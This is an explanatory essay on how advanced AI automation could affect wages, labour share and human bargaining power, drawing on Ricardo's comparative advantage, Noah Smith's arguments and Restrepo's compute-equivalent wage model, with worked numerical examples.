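# Human Bargaining Power When Machines Can Do the Work: Wages, Trade and Income under Advanced Automation

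## The argument that cheap machine labour would leave people without leverage

Most adults live on what they or someone in their household earns by working. AI developers are trying to build machines that could do nearly any job. Economists, AI researchers and company executives disagree about how such machines would affect wages and the influence people have because others need their work.

Suppose a bookkeeper checks invoices for a small firm and spends $8 a day on food. Software can now check the same invoices just as well for $2 a day. If the firm can buy as much of the software as it needs at that price, the owner has no reason to pay the bookkeeper more than $2. The owner may accept an offer to work for that wage, but it would cover only a quarter of the bookkeeper's food. Threatening to quit will not raise the wage, because the owner can have the software running within hours at no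 extra cost. Today the bookkeeper would look for a job that machines do badly, in a nursery or a restaurant kitchen. The worry about leverage concerns an economy in which machines can do those jobs well and cheaply too.

In economists' terms, the bookkeeper's marginal product has fallen. The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more unit of work, such as a day, and it sets the wage in a competitive market. An employer who pays less loses workers to rivals who can offer a little more and still profit, while one who pays more loses money on the extra day. The bookkeeper works as carefully as before, but another day of bookkeeping now saves the firm only the $2 it would otherwise spend on software. That is below the subsistence wage, the lowest wage that buys what a person needs to stay alive.

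Bargaining power is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose something if the two made no deal. It depends on each side's outside option, which is what that side gets if negotiations fail. Suppose a business owner can have software do a day of bookkeeping for $2. If a bookkeeper turns down the same work at that price, the owner can use the software and lose nothing, so the bookkeeper has no bargaining power. The bookkeeper's outside option might be the next-best job, savings or a state benefit. A bookkeeper with a year's money in the bank could turn down the $2, but could not make the owner pay $3.

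The economy's labour share is the fraction of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, land and other assets. Compute is the computing capacity available to run AI systems, and chips and power limit how much there is at any moment. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but the one that matters for wages is technology that can do all economically valuable work, including physical work through machines. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, also includes any new tasks that the economy might create later. If AGI could do those tasks too, displaced workers could no longer count on moving into new occupations, as many have done in the past.

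### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Automation can push the market value of human work toward zero.
2. A party's bargaining power depends on what others lose when that party withholds what it offers.
3. Most people have little to offer but their work.
4. People without leverage or assets get goods only through the goodwill of others.

If automation does push the value of work that far, it follows that most people's access to goods becomes insecure.

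Much of this reasoning predates ChatGPT. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) distinguished machines that augment people from machines that replace them. People who work with augmenting machines stay indispensable and can insist on a share of what they help to produce, while people who are replaced lose bargaining power with employers and in politics. Brynjolfsson wrote that a fully automated economy could still pay everyone an income, but the recipients would be in "a weak bargaining position" if the people in control of the technology later decided to cut it.

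*The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies the argument to governments. It argues that they would stop investing in citizens once AI supplied the revenue, leaving people to depend, at best, on "benevolent charity". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working without that need. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is more guarded about the size of the problem. It calls large and lasting job loss "a decent possibility" and proposes long-term income support in case the demand for labour falls for good.

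### Jobs, wages, labour share and welfare

People debating AI and work often confuse four claims: that there will be no jobs, that wages will be low, that the labour share will be small, and that people will live badly. Any one of these can be true while the other three are false. To illustrate, we can imagine four islands, each with 100 working-age adults and a few families who own the machines, where bare subsistence costs $10,000 a year.

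| Island | What has gone wrong | Adults in paid work | Yearly wage | Labour share | What each adult can spend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Too few jobs | 50 | $60,000 | 60% | At least $30,000 |
| B | Low wages | 100 | $4,000 | 80% | $34,000 |
| C | Small labour share | 100 | $60,000 | 10% | $60,000 |
| D | Low welfare | 100 | $60,000 | 60% | $4,000 |

On island A, half the adults find no work, but a tax on the machine owners pays each unemployed adult $30,000. On B, everyone works for less than subsistence, and relatives overseas send each adult $30,000. B's economy is poor, and most of its income is still wages. Gifts from abroad do not count toward national income, so they do not change the labour share. On C, the machines produce so much that good wages for everyone add up to only a tenth of income. On D, a ruler takes $56,000 of every wage. Island A has too few jobs rather than none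 because without any paid work the labour share would also be zero.

Barnett makes two of these distinctions explicitly. Anyone can get a job by accepting low enough pay, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of whether people can live on what they earn. And people whose wages fall below subsistence would not necessarily starve, since dividends, government benefits or charity could make up the difference.

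The conclusion that people's access to goods would be insecure is a further claim. The adults on B live well as long as their relatives keep sending money, and the jobless on A do so as long as the tax lasts. Their present comfort is no evidence that either payment will continue. A fall in people's wages would not by itself show that their access is insecure, because those who own enough shares or land can live off them.

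### Where the premises are open to doubt

Poorly paid workers can still have leverage as a group. Refuse collectors earn modest wages because a city can easily replace any one of them, but if they all strike, rubbish piles up within days. Their collective leverage depends on what would be lost if everyone stopped working, whereas marginal product measures only the loss from one day less of work. The argument therefore holds only if machines could do everyone's work at once, which is a stronger condition than machines holding wages down.

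Workers' leverage also depends on law and organisation. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, blames sluggish American wages on policy decisions that shifted power toward employers, and puts little of the blame on technology. It wants policy to strengthen workers' bargaining position. That is a good answer while employers still need a workforce. But a union gains leverage by getting many people to withhold their work together, which would achieve little where machines could take over the whole job.

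People also have more than their labour. Some own houses or pensions, nearly all buy things, and in a democracy they vote. Drago and Laine list votes and credible threats to a regime, along with taxes and profits, among the reasons powerful organisations take notice of ordinary people. So how "little" most people have to offer besides work varies, for example between a homeowner in a stable democracy and a tenant in a dictatorship. Brynjolfsson gives a reason to expect automation to shrink what people hold. Much of a worker's knowledge is inseparable from the worker, so an employer who needs it has to keep paying. A bookkeeper who knows which suppliers overcharge takes that knowledge with them when they leave. Once that knowledge is in software, the firm can own and copy it.

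The argument uses the word "goodwill" loosely. Pensioners live for decades without selling any work, and few would call a state pension a favour, because law and votes protect it. A defender of the argument can reply that today's workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw them in turn, so pensioners' security also depends on an economy that needs workers. US public finances are consistent with that reply. Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* reports that 48% of federal revenue in 2023 came from income taxes and 36% from payroll taxes. Income tax also falls on investment returns, but a government funded this way has a strong interest in people earning wages.

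The economist Dean Baker (2026) puts more trust in institutions. In *On the Money*, he doubts that AI will bring a productivity boom and adds that a boom need not hurt workers. US productivity grew by roughly 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, and institutions that promoted equality turned the growth into rapid wage gains for the vast majority of Americans. This is good evidence that fast productivity growth and rising pay can go together. But the economy of that period could not run without its workers, so the evidence doesn't show whether the same institutions would keep working in an economy that could run without them.

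Most of the dispute concerns the market value of work. The historical record supports those who doubt the argument. By Brynjolfsson's figures, median pay for an hour of labour has grown more than tenfold since 1820. Amodei explains that when machines do 90% of a job, workers can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so each produces and earns more. When machines do nearly everything, as in farming, people move to other industries. He thinks AI will probably break this pattern because it matches the general range of human mental abilities, so it would also be good at the jobs people would move to. AI companies also test their models for weaknesses and train the next version to remove them, which shortens the time before machines can do any remaining 10%.

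Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that wages would fall to zero and people would lose their economic agency, but the paper's equations do not support this. In its first model, the wage is proportional to L raised to the power β − 1, where L is the amount of human work and β is less than 1. The exponent is negative, so the wage rises as L shrinks, but Stiefenhofer concludes the opposite. Barnett's simplest model counts machines as additional workers, which avoids this mistake. L then grows enormously, each extra worker adds less to output from the same factories and land, and the wage falls. Whether it keeps falling depends on how fast factories and technology grow alongside the machines.

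Other doubts are about when, or whether, AI will replace much human work. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, sorts the participants into camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work within roughly a decade. They include Amodei and the economist Anton Korinek, who has written that labour may become "optional for the economy". The "patient", among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect any such change to take several decades, because AI systems make unpredictable errors and firms reorganise slowly. If this camp is right, people have longer to prepare, but the value of work could still fall eventually. The "excited", where Tawil places the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more work for people than it removes, which, if correct,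 would make the argument's premise false.

Amodei says that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies, but robots are well behind. The makers of a warehouse robot told Lichtenberg that the field lacks training data (Lichtenberg 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). A Chinese report from November found that factories and warehouses took only 18% of the roughly 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, and that one brand's robots took an hour to do what a person does in 30 to 42 minutes (古月 2026, *机器人开始“上班”了，但“顶班”还差最后几毫米*). Humanoids from the US company Figure completed 56% of household-task trials in homes they had not seen before (Salvador 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

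So the bookkeeper can still take a job in a restaurant kitchen. Amodei doubts that this will last long, since capable AI could speed up the design of robots and then control them. Some commentators answer that people would keep finding work even if machines became better at every task, because of comparative advantage, which means that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising and trading. Barnett accepts that the gain exists but says it need not be large enough to buy food.

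## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it does not

Someone has an absolute advantage in a good if they can produce more of it than another party with the same resources. They have a comparative advantage if they give up less of other goods than the other party does to produce each unit, which economists call having a lower opportunity cost. Even someone who is better at everything has limited time, so they can gain by leaving some work to others.

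The classic example comes from David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). England needs 100 workers for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, so it has an absolute advantage in both. If each country makes both goods for itself, England uses 220 workers and Portugal 170. Suppose instead that England makes cloth for both countries, Portugal makes wine for both, and England trades half its cloth for half of Portugal's wine. England then needs 200 workers and Portugal 160, and both countries consume as much as before.

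### Trade between a person and an AI system

Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports an hour or, by controlling kitchen robots, cook 50 meals. A person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals in the same time. The AI system is 100 times as productive at reports and 25 times as productive at meals.

The AI system can write 100 reports in the time it takes to cook 50 meals, so it gives up 2 reports for each meal. The person gives up only half a report for each meal. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in meals, and the AI system has one in reports.

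The person and the system's owner both gain if a meal trades for between half a report and 2 reports. At 1 report per meal, the owner gives up half as many reports as they would by having the system cook, and the person gets a report for half an hour of cooking instead of an hour of writing. If a meal traded for less than half a report, the person would do better to write their own reports, and if it traded for more than 2, the owner would have the system cook.

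The price depends on how much each side can make. Imagine an economy with 1,000 people and 1,000 AI systems. The people can cook 2,000 meals an hour together, but buyers want many more, so some of the AI systems must cook too. If a meal sold for more than 2 reports, AI firms would switch systems from writing to cooking until the price fell. If it sold for less, they would switch systems back to writing. The price therefore stays at 2 reports, and a person who cooks 2 meals an hour can exchange them for 4 reports, four times as many as they could write themselves in that hour. A person who wants only meals gains nothing from the trade, since they still get 2 an hour.

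Restrepo (2025), who models an economy with AGI in *We Won't be Missed*, calls it a mistake to infer from comparative advantage that each side will specialise completely, leaving certain jobs entirely to humans. Ricardo's two-country example requires only that at least one side specialise. A partner with enough resources makes both goods and sets the price between them, as the AI firms do here. Restrepo also explains why complete specialisation would not last in a growing economy. A fixed number of people can cook only so many meals, while the output of reports grows with the supply of compute. If the economy needs more of both to keep growing, it will eventually be profitable to have AI systems cook too. People may keep some work to themselves, but only work that growth does not depend on. In Restrepo's model, wages end up at or below the value of the compute that would do the same work,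 which in this example is 2.4 minutes of an AI system's time for each hour of a person's.

A price of 2 reports per meal is the most the person could get, but it leaves them with no bargaining power. An AI firm gives up 2 reports whether it buys the meal or has its own system cook it, so it loses nothing if the person refuses to sell. Refusing together would not help. If all 1,000 people stopped selling their meals, AI firms could replace the 2,000 meals an hour by moving 40 systems to cooking. The firms would give up 4,000 reports an hour, the same amount they had paid for the meals.

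### What happens as the AI improves

Suppose the AI system becomes ten times better at both tasks, so that it can write 1,000 reports or cook 500 meals an hour. It still gives up 2 reports for each meal it cooks, so the price of a meal does not change, and neither does the person's income. But total output is much larger, so with one AI system for each person, people's share of the value produced falls from about 4% to 0.4%. The table shows this case and three in which the AI improves at only one task.

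| AI output per hour | Price of a meal | What the person sells | Person's hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reports or 50 meals | 2 reports | Meals | 2 meals or 4 reports |
| 1,000 reports or 500 meals | 2 reports | Meals | 2 meals or 4 reports |
| 1,000 reports or 50 meals | 20 reports | Meals | 2 meals or 40 reports |
| 100 reports or 200 meals | 0.5 reports | Either | 2 meals or 1 report |
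| 100 reports or 500 meals | 0.2 reports | Reports | 5 meals or 1 report |

People do best when AI improves at something other than what they sell. If the AI gets ten times better only at reports, the cook can buy ten times as many reports. If it gets four times better only at meals, it is exactly 100 times as productive as the cook at both tasks, and the gains from trade disappear. If it improves further at meals, the cook should switch to writing reports. In reality, that would mean retraining, possibly more than once.

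In every row, the person can get at least the 2 meals or 1 report for an hour's work that they could make alone. Comparative advantage guarantees no more than that. If the person took ten hours to cook a meal, they could trade at these prices and still starve.

The economist Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, points out that recent models of automation have the same mathematical structure as Ricardo's model of trade, with machines and workers in place of the two countries and tasks in place of goods. The models can leave some tasks to people even when machines are better at all of them, because leaving people idle would waste what they can produce. But Susskind says this does not show how much demand there will be for that work, or whether it will pay enough to live on. In his earlier models, wages can fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. *Why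 I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs either.

In one simulation in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people sort into the right jobs but wages still fall, both for people who are good at coordinating and for people whose strength is producing things themselves. AI in this simulation becomes more competent at most things but stays poor at coordination. The coordinators move from human teams to AI teams, where they still earn more than they could elsewhere, and the producers leave employment.

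### Hiring costs and rented kitchens

So far, trading has cost nothing and the person has needed only time to cook a meal. Neither is realistic.

Suppose hiring a person for an hour costs an AI firm 5 reports in supervision, space and legal liability. The 2 meals the person makes in that hour are worth only 4 reports, so the firm would lose 1 report an hour even if the person worked for free, and no trade takes place. In *You are not a horse* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht makes the similar point that employing a person alongside AI does not justify the wage if the two together produce only slightly more than the AI would alone. He is sceptical, however, that human work will disappear.

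Better AI can make this problem worse. Suppose an AI system spends one minute giving instructions and checking results for each hour a person cooks, and the meals cooked in that hour are worth 4 reports. At first, the AI's minute is worth about 1.7 reports, so the firm can pay the person up to 2.3 reports an hour. Once the AI is ten times faster, its minute is worth about 17 reports. The firm would then lose by employing the person even at a wage of zero, although the person cooks as well as before.

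A person whom nobody will hire can still cook for themselves if they have a kitchen. Suppose kitchens are scarce, and competition among AI firms drives the rent to 20 reports an hour. An AI system cooks 50 meals in that hour, so the rent adds only 0.4 reports to the cost of each meal, and the price rises from 2 reports to 2.4. The person cooks 2 meals in an hour, which would sell for 4.8 reports, far less than the rent. They can write reports instead, if they have somewhere to do it, but an hour of writing now buys about 0.4 of a meal, whereas an hour of cooking produced 2 meals before AI firms wanted the kitchens.

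Someone who owns a kitchen is much better off. They can stop cooking and rent the kitchen to an AI firm for 20 reports an hour, enough to buy more than 8 meals. But that income comes from owning the kitchen, so a person with only their labour to sell gets none of it.

Ricardo recognised that his example depended on capital staying at home. English investors were reluctant to send their money abroad, so it employed English workers. If capital and labour could move freely, he wrote, making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal would benefit English capitalists and consumers in both countries. People and AI systems share one economy, where nothing comparable stops investors from moving capital from human workers to machines. An investor can sell a kitchen built for human cooks and buy robots with the money, and the cooks cannot follow that capital as English clothworkers could have followed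 capital to Portugal.

### Noah Smith's case for well-paid work

The best-known argument that comparative advantage could protect workers is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have good jobs, many of them similar to today's. Similarly, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from deals.

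Smith argues that compute limits AI the way time limits the venture capitalist. In an example from *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (republished in full in 2026), a certain amount of compute can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor can provide one worth $200. But the same compute could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use it for that and leave the appointment to the doctor.

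The example works only while compute stays expensive. Suppose compute becomes plentiful enough that the amount needed for an AI appointment worth $1,000 falls in price to $900. A patient who pays that price comes out $100 ahead. The human doctor's appointment is worth $200, so the doctor can charge no more than $100 to offer as good a deal. If the price of compute falls to $800, the doctor has to work for nothing.

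Smith answers that compute will not become cheap in terms of opportunity cost. More AI makes society richer, so people spend more on AI's best uses, and the opportunity cost of using it for anything else keeps rising. This is right about the value of an hour of AI time, but a worker's pay also depends on how much AI time it would take to replace them. When the AI in the earlier example becomes ten times better at both tasks, an hour of its time rises in value from 50 meals to 500. It also needs only a tenth as long to cook the person's 2 meals, so the cost of replacing the person stays the same. For pay to rise as Smith hopes, AI has to improve faster at other work than at the person's own, or people have to value human work more as they get richer.

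Smith worries more about resources that both people and AI need, such as energy. If AI companies could easily turn more energy into more compute, they might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and households sometimes run short. He thinks that governments would probably intervene, but that they may not need to, because energy is not the only limit on making chips. The cost of a chip factory, for example, doubles about every four years.

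In March 2024, the blogger Steve Newman emailed Smith to ask why an owner who cared only about growth would not spend everything on more chip factories. Their exchange appears in Newman's *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman pointed out that even if the newest kind of factory became too expensive, companies could go on building older ones, and Smith agreed. They also agreed on what would have to happen for people to be all right:

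- a natural limit on making more AI
- a legal limit, such as a cap on the energy that data centres use
- redistribution of wealth

Without any of these, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI could replace every human skill. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit. In the introduction to the 2026 repost, Smith stresses that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and recommends laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. His position is therefore closer to his critics' than the essay's title suggests.

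Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, published in May 2026, still defends the argument. It acknowledges that comparative advantage does not determine how the gains from trade are divided, but expects compute to stay scarce, partly because transistors can shrink only until they are about as wide as an atom, which would make chips roughly 140 times as dense as today's. This is weak evidence. By Econlib's own figures, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Chip density rose by far less than that, so most of the saving had other causes. A limit on how small transistors can be also does not limit how many chips factories can make.

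Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, rejects the fear that machines will do everything. In his example, Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, while Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. A banana costs Betty 2 carrots and Adam 4, so Adam should grow carrots even though Betty is better at that too. The logic is sound, but Adam is in a much better position than workers might be with AI, because he is almost as good as Betty at growing carrots and she can't be copied.

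### Copies of AI workers and the fate of horses

Maxwell Tabarrok's *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues from history instead. Over the past few centuries, population growth and better transport have brought less skilled workers into competition with huge numbers of people who are better than them at most things, yet the less skilled workers' wages rose. Tabarrok first attributed this to comparative advantage, but in a follow-up, *What about the horses* (2025), he wrote that it was mostly due to better technology and capital accumulation. That weakens the case for relying on comparative advantage, since technology and capital could favour machines in future.

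In the follow-up, Tabarrok also makes a new argument about perfect substitutes. AI would be a perfect substitute for people if it could replace them at the same rate in every task, for example by doing the work of ten engineers, ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok expects AI's advantage to vary much more from task to task. If it does, each extra person can free AI systems for the work they do best, and people produce more when there are more AI systems. He thinks horses fared badly because engines were about 100 times better at every task horses did. He also notes that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and own the machines.

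Tabarrok concedes that higher output may not raise wages, because the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises. One commenter on *What about the horses* questioned whether it would help workers at all if machines' advantage were larger in some tasks than in others. In the commenter's example, an engine has 100 times the power of a horse but only 10 times its torque. The engine is not a perfect substitute for the horse, but every car buyer would still choose the engine.

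Another commenter objected that arguments from comparative advantage treat the number of workers as fixed. It takes about 20 years and $300,000 to raise and train a new human worker, and about 20 minutes to start a new AI one. But copying alone does not lower the cook's income. If AI firms doubled their 1,000 systems, a meal would still trade for 2 reports and the person would still cook 2 meals an hour. People are harmed when every copy needs electricity, land or a kitchen, and AI firms outbid them for these. In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argues that if AI can do the same work using fewer resources than it takes to keep a person alive, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it would be more productive to use those resources for AI.

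The history of horses also shows that working alongside machines for a long time does not guarantee future work. By Albrecht's figures, the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840. Their number grew more than sixfold as railways spread across the country, reaching 27.3 million by 1920. Then tractors and motor vehicles took over nearly all their work. By 1960 the horse population was 85% below its peak, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*.

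### Yudkowsky's objection

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against relying on Ricardo's principle for protection from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He accepts that both sides can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, but argues that one side might gain more by taking what the other has. European settlers could have profited from trading with Native Americans, but the land may have been worth more to them than the trade. Ricardo's principle likewise does not imply that people could use the sunlight falling on Earth to make something a superintelligence would value more than the sunlight.

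A reply, *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, argues that cases like these fall outside Ricardo's theory. In his model, either country can refuse to trade and live on what it makes, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off. Horses could not refuse the deal they got. If a dictator conquered Portugal, it would still be efficient to have the Portuguese make wine, but they might end up with less wine than they had on their own.

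People have legal protections that horses never had, and while those hold, nobody can just take their land. But the law does not stop AI firms from outbidding a tenant for a kitchen. Someone who owns nothing but their labour could therefore lose the option of working for themselves, even if nobody steals from them.

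## How the cost of compute caps wages

The cook who traded meals for reports could earn no more than the value of the AI time needed to cook the same meals. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, shows that a similar cap applies to a whole economy with AGI, whatever the mix of tasks and skills. In his model, people can still earn a wage, but adding more compute eventually stops raising it, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

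### People and compute as substitutes

For every kind of work that has economic value, Restrepo defines α as the number of units of compute needed to match one unit of human work. The total amount of work on a task is then:

human work + (compute used ÷ α)

Suppose α, the number of units of compute needed to do one person's work, is 2 for bookkeeping and 50 for therapy. Ten people and 100 units of compute could then do the work of 60 bookkeepers, but only 12 therapists. Better algorithms reduce α. If AI cannot do a task at all, α is infinite.

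Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives. In the model, this means α becomes finite for every task and eventually settles at a level above zero. AI can then do any task with enough compute, though using it may not be worthwhile. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy that machines use. Restrepo applies the assumption even to therapy, arguing that a system that knew the patient perfectly and never got tired could make up for the missing human touch. If this takes a great deal of compute, α for therapy is very high.

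He also assumes that compute, though finite at any moment, keeps growing without limit. By his figures, the world's computers could perform about 10^15 calculations per second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007, and can now perform about 10^21. He cites an estimate that the total could eventually reach 10^54.

Finally, markets are competitive and the economy has constant returns to scale, so doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

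### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output can grow without limit only if the amount of this work or the value of an extra unit does too. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning that output can keep growing while the amount of this work and the value of an extra unit both stay bounded. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics may be supplementary.

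As in the example of the cook, AI eventually takes on all the work that growth depends on, even if people still do some of it. If only people did one of these bottleneck tasks, an extra unit of it would become ever more valuable, while the value of compute in other uses would not keep rising, so it would eventually be worth using compute for the task. Supplementary work can stay exclusively human because an extra unit of it may never become valuable enough to justify the compute.

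Economists often use "bottleneck" for something much smaller, such as the one step in a process that still needs a person. Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's chapter in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They say that one of the main comments when he presented it at a conference was that he should choose another word.

The press has presented the chapter's message more confidently than Restrepo does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports that most human work will survive because it is too unimportant to replace. Restrepo calls this an "intriguing possibility" and does not estimate how much of today's work is supplementary.

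### Deriving the wage

Imagine an economy with 100 workers, who can all do both farm work and repairs. Both are bottlenecks, and together they produce baskets of goods:

baskets = 2 × √(farm work × repairs)

Without AI, output is highest when 50 people farm and 50 do repairs. They produce 2 × √(50 × 50) = 100 baskets, or one per person.

Now suppose that one unit of compute can do one unit of either kind of work. If there are Q units of compute, people and AI can do Q + 100 units of work in total. They produce the most by splitting it equally between farming and repairs, which gives Q + 100 baskets. An extra worker adds one basket however much compute there is, so the wage is always one basket.

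Restrepo's general result has the same form. He measures each worker in compute-equivalent units (CEU), the compute needed to replace that person. If someone can do several tasks, the CEU is the α of whichever task would take the most compute, because that is where the person saves the most. When AI does some of all the work, output tends toward:

Y = A(Q + CEU × H)

Y is output, H is the number of workers, and A is both the output from one more unit of compute and the price of compute. Before AGI, compute and people multiply each other's output, so more compute makes each worker more valuable, but in this formula their contributions are only added together.

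One more worker frees up CEU units of compute, each of which can produce A elsewhere. The worker's marginal product is therefore A × CEU, and this sets the competitive wage, called the compute-equivalent wage.

In the farming and repairs example, A and CEU are both 1 and H is 100:

| Compute (Q) | Output | Wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
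| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls in this table. The labour share shrinks because compute adds to output and workers' total pay stays the same.

People who do supplementary work earn less than the cap. Suppose AI needs 3 units of compute to paint a portrait, and the same compute could produce 3 baskets elsewhere. If buyers would pay more than 3 baskets for another portrait, having AI paint some would be profitable. Portrait painting therefore stays entirely human only if there are enough painters to keep the price below 3 baskets. If half of them retired, the price might rise, but only to 3 baskets, when AI would start painting too. So a job that AI never does can be secure and still never pay more than the cost of replacing the worker with AI.

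### How large the numbers might be

There is no direct measure of the compute needed to replace a worker, but estimates of the brain's computing power give a rough idea, if AI software became as efficient as the brain. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek use a figure of 10^15 calculations per second. On that basis, they estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If that growth continued, the chips in use after about eight years could run 8 billion virtual workers, one for every person alive today. If the brain performs 10^18 calculations per second, the top of Restrepo's range, reaching 8 billion would take about 16 years.

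At that point, labour's share in the model could be at most about a half, and it would keep falling. (Lichtenberg gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined, but Restrepo gives it for a single brain.)

However, the formula describes only where an economy ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Benzell thinks it more than 90% likely that the labour share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60% to perhaps 5%, 10% or 20%. He sees a less than 10% chance that it falls below 1% in that time, partly because some services, such as certain religious rites, require a person.

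Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, calculates a similar cap in dollars for tasks where AI can already substitute for people. Suppose an hour of skilled office work takes an hour on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and the chip rents for $2 an hour. A person as productive as the AI can then earn at most $2 an hour on that work, and someone twice as productive at most $4. If a small model can do the work with a twentieth of the compute, the cap for the equally productive person falls to 10 cents an hour.

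These figures illustrate the calculation and are not estimates of what anyone will earn. They depend heavily on the amount of compute per hour of work, which Zhu assumes. The cap also applies to tasks, and most jobs still combine tasks AI can do with tasks it can't. In Zhu's example, a junior paralegal spends 80% of their time on work for which AI is a close substitute, such as extracting clauses from contracts. A senior litigator spends only 30% of their time on such work, and AI may make the other 70% more valuable. Employers may also pay extra for someone who can take legal responsibility or whom clients trust.

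### The no-AGI-zone argument

Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were in an economy without any compute. Suppose the 100 workers in the example used to earn one basket each, and the AGI economy paid them only 0.8 each. Ten of them could move to a zone without AI, where five would farm and five would do repairs, as before, and together they would produce 10 baskets. The AGI economy would lose only 8 baskets, because workers in a competitive market are paid what they add to output. Total output would therefore rise by 2 baskets. This is impossible because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so the wage must be at least one basket.

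The proof requires only that people could set up such a zone, even if nobody does. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) had earlier reached a related result under different assumptions: new technology raises average wages if investment goods, such as machines, become cheaper relative to consumer goods.

AGI raises wages above their level without AI when some of the work people do takes more compute to replace than the rest. If repairs take 4 units of compute and farming still takes 1, a unit of compute produces half a basket. All the workers do repairs, and each saves 4 units of compute, so the wage is 0.5 × 4 = 2 baskets. When both tasks take the same amount of compute, as in the table above, wages are the same with AGI as without AI.

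The proof concerns total wages, so individual workers can still lose badly. Suppose 50 people can only farm and 50 can only do repairs. AI needs 1 unit of compute to do a repairer's work, but it becomes so good at farming that it needs only 0.01 to do a farm worker's. A unit of compute now produces 10 baskets, so repairers earn 10 baskets each, while farm workers earn 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Total wages rise from 100 baskets to 505, but half the workforce takes a 90% pay cut. A government could compensate the farm workers out of the gains, but the proof doesn't imply that it would.

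Restrepo also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land, energy and other resources. Benzell compares Restrepo's assumption to the idea that anyone can go to the forest and make a knife from the wood. A powerful AI might use the wood first. Restrepo acknowledges the problem, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if it did not, he argues, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would rise, though people who own none of these inputs might not share in that gain.

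The starting point also matters, because Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute, whereas today's workers already use a lot of it. In *Discussion*, their published comments on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They cite historical evidence that wages fall when automation mainly replaces workers' most expert tasks. Their objection is strong because even in Restrepo's own model, total wages can fall on the way to full automation.

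### Two routes to the same wage

Restrepo compares a transition limited by compute with one limited by algorithms. In the first, AI can do a task long before there is enough compute to make using it worthwhile. In the second, compute is plentiful and firms adopt AI as soon as it can do the task.

The example in which repairs take 4 units of compute and farming takes 1 shows how much this matters. All 100 workers can again do either job. In the middle column below, AI can do both jobs from the start. In the right-hand column, it can farm from the start but can do repairs only once compute reaches 10,000 units.

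| Compute | Wage when compute is the limit | Wage when algorithms are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 2 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 5 |
| Just under 10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 or more | 2 | 2 |

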